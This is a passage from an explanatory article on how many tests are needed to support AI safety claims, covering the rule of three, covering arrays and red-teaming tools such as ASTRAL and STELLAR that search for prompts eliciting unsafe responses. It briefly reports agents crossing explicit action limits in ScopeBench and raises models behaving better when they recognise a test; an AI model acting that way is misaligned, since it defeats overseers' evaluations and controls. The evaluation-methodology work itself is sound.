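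The self-driving company Waymo recently had to do that. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles removed freeways from Waymo's permit after the company's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also paused freeway rides in its other markets. This removed every scenario involving freeways. But freeways were within the permitted domain when the failures happened, so declaring a domain is no evidence that the system is safe throughout it.

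### General-purpose assistants

Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because its software chooses the route, but with a general-purpose assistant, the user chooses the topic. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools they need for them, from general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet for many kinds of task. Restricting a general-purpose assistant to a few topics would simplify its safety tests but take away most of what people use it for.

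Specialised assistants also have this problem, though in a milder form, because they usually accept free text. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only answer questions about how to use a clinical research platform, but that users can still ask for a diagnosis. The developer can leave medical advice out of the specification only if the assistant reliably declines to give any.

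Lei and colleagues tested whether models stay within their assigned purpose. They gave 20 open-weight models the roles of 21 specialised assistants, with explicit lists of what to answer and what to refuse, then asked them unrelated exam questions. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of these questions. When the researchers disguised the same questions as requests relevant to the assistant's job, the failure rate rose to 71%.

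| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused (English) | Disguised off-topic questions refused (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Mistral had a high refusal rate, but it also refused many questions it was supposed to answer, accepting only 73% of them. The exam questions were harmless, so a model that answered one it should have refused did not necessarily give anyone dangerous advice. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

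But more recent agents have similar difficulties. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents worked on 30 tasks under pressure to reach a goal, with explicit limits on their actions. They crossed those limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

Restricting an assistant's scope in its instructions makes the scenarios outside that scope easier to judge, but does not remove them. Medical, legal and financial questions can all share one level, "out of scope", for which the right response is to decline or redirect the user. A judge then has to recognise a refusal or redirection instead of weighing the quality of the advice against the user's circumstances. The developer still has to test that level with a wide range of topics and ways of disguising a request.

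Removing a tool is a firmer restriction. An agent without a payment tool cannot send money, even if a user persuades it to try. No similar restriction works for advice, because an assistant gives both safe and unsafe advice through the same text output.

The developer of a general-purpose assistant can narrow its safety claim. A report might cover only adults who ask about debt, in English, in the consumer app. That could make the number of scenarios manageable, and the result would be informative about those users. But it would not cover a health question that one of them asks next in the same conversation.

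## Why testing every scenario is infeasible

*Exhaustive testing* means testing every scenario often enough to support a stated limit on its harm rate. The argument that developers cannot do this has five premises:

1. The developer wants to claim that the harm rate is within the limit in every scenario.
2. The specification has *N* scenarios.
3. Each scenario needs *n* tests.
4. Results in one scenario say nothing about the harm rate in another.
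5. The developer can afford fewer than *N* × *n* tests.

If all five are true, testing cannot support the claim. The developer has to multiply *N* by *n* only because of premises 1 and 4. If the developer knew that every scenario had the same harm rate, *n* tests anywhere in the table would be enough. A developer who only wanted to limit the average harm rate could test a random sample of *n* real conversations, however many scenarios they fell into. Most alternatives to exhaustive testing give up one of these two premises.

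The other premises are numerical. *N* can range from 27 to 390,625, the number of combinations in Sorokin and colleagues' example. The number of tests per scenario depends on how strict the limit is.

### How many tests one scenario needs

Suppose a developer tests one scenario *n* times and sees no unsafe response. This *null result* is reassuring only if a system that broke the limit would have been unlikely to produce it. If the harm rate is *p*, each response is safe with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all come out safe with probability

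(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a run of 100 tests would come out entirely safe about 90% of the time, so that result is almost no evidence against that rate. By a common convention, the developer runs enough tests that, at that rate, all of them would come out safe less than 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or just over 2,994, so the developer needs 2,995 tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same formula to work out what safety tests can establish.

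This calculation can be simplified because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The highest harm rate compatible with a null result, by the 5% standard, is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a chatbot gave only safe answers in 300 tests of debt questions from people like James, the developer could claim a harm rate below about 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

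The 5% means that a system with a harm rate exactly at the limit would pass this test 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how likely a low harm rate seemed before the tests.

The figure of 2,995 tests is also a minimum, because it is enough only if every response is safe. If one response is unsafe, the developer needs about 4,740 tests in total to support the same limit. Even a system with a harm rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of giving at least one unsafe response in 2,995 tests.

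### Multiplying by the number of scenarios

The table shows how many tests the whole specification needs and how long they would take to run one after another, at the five seconds per test that Sorokin and colleagues assumed.

| Harm rate to rule out in each scenario | Tests per scenario | Total for 27 scenarios | Total for 390,625 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 135 (11 minutes) | 1.95 million (113 days) |
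| 1% | 299 | 8,073 (11 hours) | 117 million (18.5 years) |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 80,865 (4.7 days) | 1.17 billion (185 years) |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 808,812 (47 days) | 11.7 billion (1,850 years) |

The argument fails for a small specification with a moderate limit. A developer with 27 scenarios could test all of them to a limit of 0.1% in under a week. Even with 390,625 scenarios, it is realistic to find the ones where a system usually fails. For example, the hypothetical System B always fails when a highly vulnerable user asks about debt, so the first test of that scenario would expose the failure. Most of the testing is needed to rule out failures that are rare *within* a scenario.

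These totals treat each scenario separately. If all 390,625 scenarios had a harm rate of 0.1%, about 19,500 of them (5%) would show no harm in 2,995 tests each. A joint guarantee over all the scenarios requires at most a 5% chance that even one such scenario shows no harm in its tests.

The simplest way to get this is to divide the 5% by the number of scenarios, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each scenario at the limit may then pass with a probability of only 0.05 / 390,625, or about 1 in 7.8 million. The number of tests per scenario becomes

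*n* = ln(0.05 / 390,625) / ln 0.999 ≈ 15,900.

The total is then 6.2 billion tests, which would take about 980 years to run one after another. The correction multiplies the number of tests by about five, which is small compared with the effect of having 390,625 scenarios. With another five-level dimension, the joint guarantee would require only about 1,600 more tests per scenario, but there would be five times as many scenarios.

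The stricter standard is also harder for a good system to meet. If the true harm rate were 0.01% everywhere, only about 20% of scenarios would complete 15,900 tests without an unsafe response, and the developer would have to keep testing the other 80%.

### How much a null result should change your mind

Kaur approaches the problem from a different direction, by asking how much a null result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a developer says a new model has half the harm rate of the old one. Either the harm rate is still *p*, or it has fallen to *p*/2. A null result is somewhat more likely if it has fallen, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

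((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio closer to zero means it favours the lower rate more strongly. For a harm rate of 0.1% and 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. Halving the odds of the higher rate would take 1,386 prompts, and cutting them to a tenth would take 4,602.

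If the developer can run at most *N*max tests, there is a lowest harm rate at which a null result can be convincing. Kaur's formula for this boundary is approximately

*p*min = −ln τ / (*N*max × (1 − *r*)),

where τ is the ratio the developer has to reach and *r* is the lower harm rate divided by the higher one. With 100,000 tests, a claimed halving of the harm rate (*r* = 0.5) and a standard of halving the odds (τ = 0.5), the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For any harm rarer than that, 100,000 safe responses in a row would not even halve the odds.

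τ should depend on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then a null result has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. At a harm rate of 0.1%, this takes 9,204 tests.

Kaur concludes that, for harms below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. It is not known which harms those are. Kaur claims only that current evidence doesn't rule out that help with chemical or biological weapons is among them. A developer with ten times the budget can lower the boundary tenfold.

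Kaur's formula covers a single category of harm. If a limit has to hold in every scenario, the tests have to be divided among the scenarios. A developer who split a billion tests evenly among 390,625 scenarios would have 2,560 for each, which puts the boundary at about 1 in 1,850. That is about 39 times as high as the boundary for one category with 100,000 tests, even with 10,000 times as many tests in total.

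### Common harms are easier

Kaur mainly argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a model gives no harmful responses to 299 prompts, testers can reject a harm rate of 1% at the 5% significance level, and seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit have at least that many prompts. If a model gave no harmful responses on AdvBench, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% would fall by a factor of almost 14.

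In a test of 520 prompts, a 1% harm rate would produce about five unsafe responses on average, and a 0.5% rate about 2.6. Seeing exactly one unsafe response therefore favours the lower rate, and seeing none favours it more strongly. When harm is rarer than about 0.13%, a single unsafe response is stronger evidence than none.

Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on the rate for one. Kaur calculated the chance that each suite would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The last column below gives the chance that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no unsafe responses.

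| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a null result at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (a Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% |

A test with an 80% chance of detecting the fall would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. The audit uses only the size of each suite, so it does not rank their quality. Two of the suites don't directly measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Kaur included them because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims about releasing a model.

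A null result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench differ measurably from ordinary chatbot queries, so a low harm rate on these benchmarks does not guarantee a low rate in ordinary use.

### Correlated prompts

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that the tests are independent. But testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the next safely. A developer therefore learns less from 25 versions of the same question about credit cards than from 25 different questions.

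A standard correction from survey research divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A developer would then need almost 10,200 prompts to get as much information as from 2,995 independent ones, and the 185 years of testing would become about 630. Kaur warns that this is a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for serious use.

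Running the same prompt several times creates the same problem. According to Kaur, 4 of 328 prompts in Anthropic's report on Claude 2 drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, for a total of 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic's report does not give the exact rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

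A developer therefore cannot reach 2,995 tests for a scenario by writing 30 prompts and running each one 100 times. The developer would measure the harm rate of those 30 prompts very precisely but learn much less about the other prompts in the scenario.

### Adaptive testing

Skilled testers usually try a prompt, look at the response and adjust the next attempt, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur treats such a campaign as one test, even if it contains 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier responses.

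The value of a campaign depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign gets a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it gets no harmful response from a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or one ninth, of their previous value. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%.

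If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, it fails equally often against both, so a failure is no evidence that a model is safe. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns in a row cut the odds that a model is unsafe by less than a factor of eight. Readers need both success rates to interpret a failed attack, so developers who publish only one leave out half of the necessary information.

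These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the first, a tester has to run the campaign against a model already known to be unsafe. The second is harder to measure because the tester needs a model known to be acceptably safe. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also make the campaign look more informative than it is.

A good campaign could therefore reduce the number of tests per scenario from thousands to a handful, but not the number of scenarios. Running two campaigns in each of 390,625 scenarios would take 781,250 campaigns, unless what a tester learned in one scenario also applied to others.

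### Claims that prompting cannot test

The multiplication also applies only to claims that can be tested by prompting the system. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) examined the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe each model and its safety. They found 56 safety claims in the sections on self-harm, violence and bias, of which only 29 could be tested by prompting.

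More tests would not help with the other 27 claims. Of these, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders could not repeat, and 6 concerned one component of the system in isolation. No prompt could objectively confirm or contradict the remaining 3.

A larger benchmark may not help with the testable claims either. The researchers compared the 29 claims with 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and found that the prompts tested only 17 of the claims. A benchmark can contain many prompts about self-harm without testing a developer's claims about self-harm.

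Moshood and colleagues also showed that a large test can require a lot of human work. They made 1,836 variations of the prompts and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with a variation. Three model judges, voting by majority, flagged 312 cases across the two models. Three researchers then read all 312 and confirmed only 19. In 159 cases, the variation had lost the harmful intent of the original, so answering it was not a failure. In another 94, the researchers decided that the model had not complied. They checked only the flagged cases, so they could not say how many failures the judges had missed.

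False alarms matter a great deal when the limit is strict. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a perfectly safe system will have a measured harm rate of 0.1% and less than a 5% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a flagged response. People would have to check the flagged responses. In 1.17 billion tests, such a judge would flag about 1.17 million safe responses. Reading them at one minute each would take about ten person-years of full-time work, or 30 if three people read every response.

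### Can developers afford it?

With 1,000 tests running at once, the 1.17 billion tests would take 68 days instead of 185 years. If each test cost one cent, the total would be $11.7 million. The joint guarantee would take about a year and cost about $62 million. Most developers could not afford that. The largest AI companies could, at least once, but they would have to repeat the tests for every new model and every scaffold.

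The price of running AI models is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold per year. For example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

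If the cost of a safety test fell at the same rate, by a factor of 13 a year, it would take ln 5 / ln 13 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, to offset a new five-level dimension. Exhaustive testing would get cheaper for a developer who added dimensions more slowly than that. Falling costs would offset an increase from eight five-level dimensions to 14, enough for the 14 factors in Kempermann and colleagues' user profiles, in less than four years. Exponential growth in the number of scenarios therefore doesn't by itself show that testing will always be infeasible, because costs can fall exponentially too.

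It is uncertain how fast prices will fall. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold per year at first but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. At the slower rate, it would take a full year of falling prices to offset the cost of adding a five-level dimension. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from 3.23-fold per year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. At 3.23-fold, offsetting the same cost would take more than 16 months.

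The more basic problem is that these figures describe the price of a fixed level of performance, and developers usually want to test their newest model. The price per science question fell so far because newer, cheaper models matched an older one's score. A developer can't test a cheaper model in place of the one it is about to release, because their harm rates might differ. Cheaper models can still do other jobs in a test, such as writing prompts, playing the user and judging responses, if they do them well enough. The cost of human reviewers does not fall with the price of AI.

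Whether the budget premise holds depends on the specification. It is false for 27 scenarios with a limit of 0.1%, and doubtful for 390,625 scenarios if the developer is rich and trusts its judge. It is clearly true for 12 five-level dimensions with a limit of 0.01%, which would require about 7.3 trillion tests and cost $73 billion at one cent each.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Engineers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers systems such as flight controls, which may be allowed no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

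Fixing bugs as testing found them did not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on real programs and estimated that just finding the last important bug in one of them would take 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input per day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this exception than flight controls are. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight system. The limits developers set for chatbots are also usually much less strict than one in a billion. Chatbots are hard to test mostly because there are so many scenarios, while for flight software a single very strict limit was enough to make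 testing infeasible.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. If no one died, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles required to show that the cars were 20% safer than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

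As with Kaur's benchmarks, more common harms were much easier to rule out. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the same fleet matches human drivers on injuries, and it could drive that far in two months.

Waymo has since driven more than 275 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported 271 million driverless miles in September 2026, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reported that the company adds about 50 million each quarter. The total does not by itself prove that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. At the current pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

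The evidence on injuries and crashes is much stronger. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

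Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an email from the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. He points out that it applies when accident-free driving is the *only* evidence of safety, and that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo changed its software and expanded to new cities while its total was growing. The total also combines all kinds of driving, so it did not rule out the trouble in freeway construction zones.

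Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could drive enough miles before letting the public use its cars, but Waymo drove most of its miles after opening its service.

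## Covering combinations of a few dimensions, and searching for failures

Many failures in ordinary programs depend on only a few inputs, so one test can reveal a failure that affects thousands of combinations. Software engineers therefore often assume that the result of one test is evidence about combinations they haven't tested. The argument against exhaustive testing assumes instead that results in one scenario can't be used to estimate the harm rate in another.

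An *interaction* is an effect that appears only when particular levels of two or more dimensions occur together. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, medium vulnerability lowered the safety scores of health advice but not of financial advice, which is a two-way interaction between vulnerability and topic. The hypothetical System B has a three-way interaction, because it fails only when a highly vulnerable user asks a consumer chatbot about debt. If its specification had eight dimensions with five levels each, the other five dimensions would make no difference. System B would then fail in 5⁵ = 3,125 of the 390,625 scenarios, and a tester would need to run only one of those 3,125 to see the failure.

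### Covering arrays

A *covering array* of strength *t* is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any *t* dimensions appears at least once. At strength two, engineers call this pairwise testing. Three dimensions with two levels each make eight scenarios, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Vulnerability | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Consumer app | Personal decision |
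| 2 | Low | Workplace tool | Research |
| 3 | High | Consumer app | Research |
| 4 | High | Workplace tool | Personal decision |

Any two columns of this table contain all four combinations of their levels. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) uses the same array to test a program on two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols.

The array leaves out four scenarios, including James's, in which a highly vulnerable user makes a personal decision in a consumer app. Tests 1, 3 and 4 each share two of his three levels. If high vulnerability made every answer in the consumer app unsafe, test 3 would reveal it, but none of the four tests would reveal a failure that required all three levels together. A developer who already worries about a particular scenario should therefore add it by hand.

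If each dimension has *v* levels, an array of strength *t* needs at least *v*ᵗ tests, because any *t* dimensions have *v*ᵗ combinations of levels and each test contains only one of them. For eight dimensions with five levels each, covering every pair of levels takes at least 25 tests, and covering every four-way combination takes at least 625.

Adding dimensions has much less effect on the size. Suppose a tester picks *N* tests at random. Each test contains a given *t*-way combination with probability 1/*v*ᵗ, so all *N* tests miss it with a probability of about e^(−*N*/*v*ᵗ). With *d* dimensions, there are C(*d*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ combinations to cover, where C(*d*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* dimensions out of *d*. The expected number of missing combinations falls below one when

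*N* > *v*ᵗ × ln(C(*d*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ).

If a random set of that size misses fewer than one combination on average, then at least one such set misses none. The number of dimensions appears only inside the logarithm, so the number of tests grows very slowly as dimensions are added. To cover every pair of levels across ten dimensions with four levels each, the formula gives 106 tests, and good algorithms find sets with far fewer.

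The table shows the sizes that a free tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) achieved for four-level dimensions, as reported in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010).

| Dimensions | Scenarios | Tests for every pair | Tests for every three-way combination | Tests for every four-way combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 million | 30 | 151 | 657 |
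| 15 | 1.07 billion | 33 | 179 | 940 |
| 20 | 1.10 trillion | 37 | 209 | 1,126 |
| 25 | 1.13 quadrillion | 39 | 233 | 1,320 |

Adding 15 dimensions multiplies the number of scenarios by about a billion but adds only nine tests to the pairwise array. Increasing the number of levels per dimension adds far more tests. Covering every four-way combination of ten dimensions takes 657 tests with four levels per dimension and 3,843 with six. NIST therefore advises testers to use fewer than about ten levels per dimension, but says hundreds of dimensions are not a problem.

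The same tool can leave out impossible combinations and cover larger combinations of some dimensions than of others. For example, a developer could cover every three-way combination of vulnerability, setting and purpose, but cover features of wording, such as politeness, only in pairs with each of these. A developer can also start with an existing benchmark, list the pairs it lacks and write tests only for those.

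A similar method works when order matters. A model may be more likely to pick whichever answer comes first in a multiple-choice question, and four answers have 24 possible orders. Six of these are enough to cover every relative order of any three answers: ADBC, DACB, BACD, BDCA, CABD and CDBA. Kuhn and colleagues call a set like this a sequence-covering array in their guide. A tester could use the same six orders to vary the order in which a user mentions four facts in a conversation.

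### How many conditions software failures need

A covering array of strength *t* is a good substitute for exhaustive testing only if failures depend on at most *t* conditions. NIST began studying this in 1999 by reading reports of real failures and counting the conditions needed to trigger each one. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

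| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | | 100% |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | | |

The most complex failure among the medical devices required four conditions: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A pairwise array would probably have missed it.

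NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing every four-way to six-way combination as "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but notes that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) limits the idea to programs whose inputs have a small number of distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

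The percentages also rest on limited evidence. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and just three of those needed more than two conditions. More importantly, the reports describe failures that somebody had already found. A failure that needs eight conditions is unlikely to occur during testing or early use, so it is unlikely to be in the data. Kuhn and colleagues note in their guide that as engineers fix the simple failures, those that remain may involve more conditions.

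Security failures are a closer comparison for chatbot misuse, because an attacker looks for the rare input that works. Of 3,045 reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker make a service unavailable, 93% needed only one condition and none needed more than three. NIST researchers and their colleagues have since spent ten years using high-strength arrays to find security flaws. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and discusses where the methods may be effective for today's more complex problems.

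None of these figures come from language models, and the figures for language models may well be different. Ordinary programs contain explicit branches, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300". Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% involved three or fewer. An error inside such a branch appears whenever its few conditions are true. Most of what a language model does isn't controlled by branches like these. Its response can depend on every word of the prompt and the earlier conversation, so a failure might require a particular combination of topic, user history, tone and sequence of messages.

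Some language-model failures depend on only two dimensions, though. Guo and colleagues found that memories about one theme mainly increased harmful answers to requests about the same theme, which is a two-way interaction between the theme of the memories and the theme of the request. A covering array would help find such failures.

NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, emphasises measuring how much of the input space the tests cover. For a self-driving car, testers would check whether their tests include enough combinations of lighting, weather, pedestrians and road markings. This check can reveal that nobody tested pedestrians in fog at night, but it doesn't measure how often the car fails in those conditions.

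### One visit is not enough

In most ordinary software, a faulty combination of inputs fails every time, but a language model may fail only sometimes. If an answer is unsafe 10% of the time when two particular levels occur together, a single test of that pair will miss the problem 90% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% takes 29 tests of the pair.

A covering array can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, even when each scenario is tested many times. For eight dimensions with five levels each, a balanced array of 125 scenarios contains every pair of levels from different dimensions exactly five times. With 599 different prompts per scenario, each pair gets 2,995 tests, enough to rule out a harm rate of 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level if none of them produces harm. That takes 74,875 tests in total, or 4.3 days at five seconds per test. Testing every possible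 scenario 2,995 times would take 185 years at the same rate. Giving every four-way combination of levels 2,995 tests would take at least 1.87 million tests, or 108 days.

However, this supports a weaker claim. If every response is safe, the developer can say that any given pair probably does not cause a harm rate of 0.1% or more *in every scenario that contains it*. The developer cannot give a limit for any single scenario outside the array. If the 125 scenarios do not include a highly vulnerable user asking a consumer chatbot about debt, System B could pass all 74,875 tests.

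This approach therefore makes a strong assumption about how scenarios are related, instead of assuming they are unrelated. Developers should state that assumption with their results, because readers could mistake a list of covered pairs for a list of safe ones.

### ASTRAL: every combination of three features

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of coverage to chatbot safety. The tool combines 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (such as slang and technical language) and five persuasion techniques (such as appeals to evidence or authority). Most of these features describe wording, so the 420 combinations are not 420 separate scenarios. But the method would work equally well for user vulnerability, setting and purpose.

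For each combination, a language model wrote three prompts, making 1,260 tests. It worked from examples of each style and technique, along with 20 prompts per category that had already produced unsafe responses. In one version of the tool, the model could also search the web, so that its prompts reflected recent news.

The tool can select a pairwise subset, but the researchers ran all 420 combinations. They could have covered every pair with 84 tests. To see how, number the levels of each feature from zero and choose the technique for each category and style by the rule

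technique = (category + style) mod 5,

where "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5. The table shows the technique assigned to each test.

| | Style 0 | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Style 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Category 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Category 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
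| Category 13 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each cell is one test that combines a category (row) with a style (column), so the tests cover all 84 pairs of the 14 categories and six styles. Every row and every column contains all five techniques, so each technique is also tested with every category and every style. No smaller set would work, because each test covers only one of the 84 pairs.

The set of 84 tests contains only a fifth of the three-way combinations in the full set of 1,260. It also tests each pair of category and style once, while the full set tests each pair 15 times. If a failure occurs 10% of the time for such a pair, the full set has a 21% chance of missing it and the smaller set has a 90% chance.

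The published results are now mainly of historical interest because the seven models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, were all from 2024 or earlier. With web search, the tool recorded 1,126 unsafe responses in 8,820 tests, or about 13%. For five of the seven models, at least two versions of the tool elicited more than twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of prompts from an older collection. Writing style made a large difference, but no persuasion technique stood out across models.

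Both sets had 90 prompts per category, but ASTRAL's generator learned from prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5, and it sometimes had access to the news. Either could explain the difference, so the comparison does not show that covering combinations caused it.

The counts for the safest models are also uncertain. The judge, GPT-3.5, wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe responses in a separate check. At that rate, it would flag about 30 of 1,260 responses from a perfectly safe model, but one version of the tool recorded only 21 unsafe responses from Llama 2. The judge's error rate must have been lower on those responses, but a tester would have to read the 21 to know how many were actually unsafe.

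### STELLAR: using results to choose the next test

ASTRAL chooses all its combinations before running any tests. STELLAR, the tool built by Sorokin and colleagues, uses the results of each round to select the next tests. Its *evolutionary search* keeps the most promising tests, recombines them and makes small random changes.

Each test starts as a list of features covering a request's content, its style and any errors in it, such as missing words. The tool encodes these features as numbers. Unordered values, such as types of venue, are numbered from zero. For ordered values, the tool divides each value's position, also counted from zero, by the number of values. A restaurant rating of 4 on the list 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 therefore becomes 1/4, or 0.25. This keeps ordered values in order during the search, so a rating of 4 is closer to 4.5 than to 5.

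A safety test then proceeds as follows:

1. The tool picks 20 random combinations of features. A language model turns each one into a prompt, with the help of five retrieved examples of malicious prompts.
2. The system under test responds, and a judge scores each response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). This is the *fitness score*, and the search tries to make it as low as possible.
3. The tool picks tests with low scores as parents and exchanges some of their features, a step called *crossover*. For example, a request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and one for a German bar rated 5 can become requests for a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5.
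4. It then changes a few features at random, which is called *mutation*. This can introduce a value that neither parent had, such as a bakery.
5. After running the new tests and removing prompts that are too similar, it keeps the best 20 and repeats the process until time runs out.

The judge has to give each response a graded score during the search. With only "safe" or "unsafe" labels, the tool could not distinguish a nearly unsafe response from a completely safe one, and would have little to guide it. At the end, the judge labels each response safe or unsafe for counting failures.

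The researchers compared this search with random testing, four-way coverage and ASTRAL on six models, giving each method two hours per run and averaging six runs. The search found the most failures on every model. Its share of unsafe responses ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B, and was on average 2.2 times that of the best alternative. ASTRAL did better than random testing and four-way coverage on only two models, and the three methods performed about equally on the other four.

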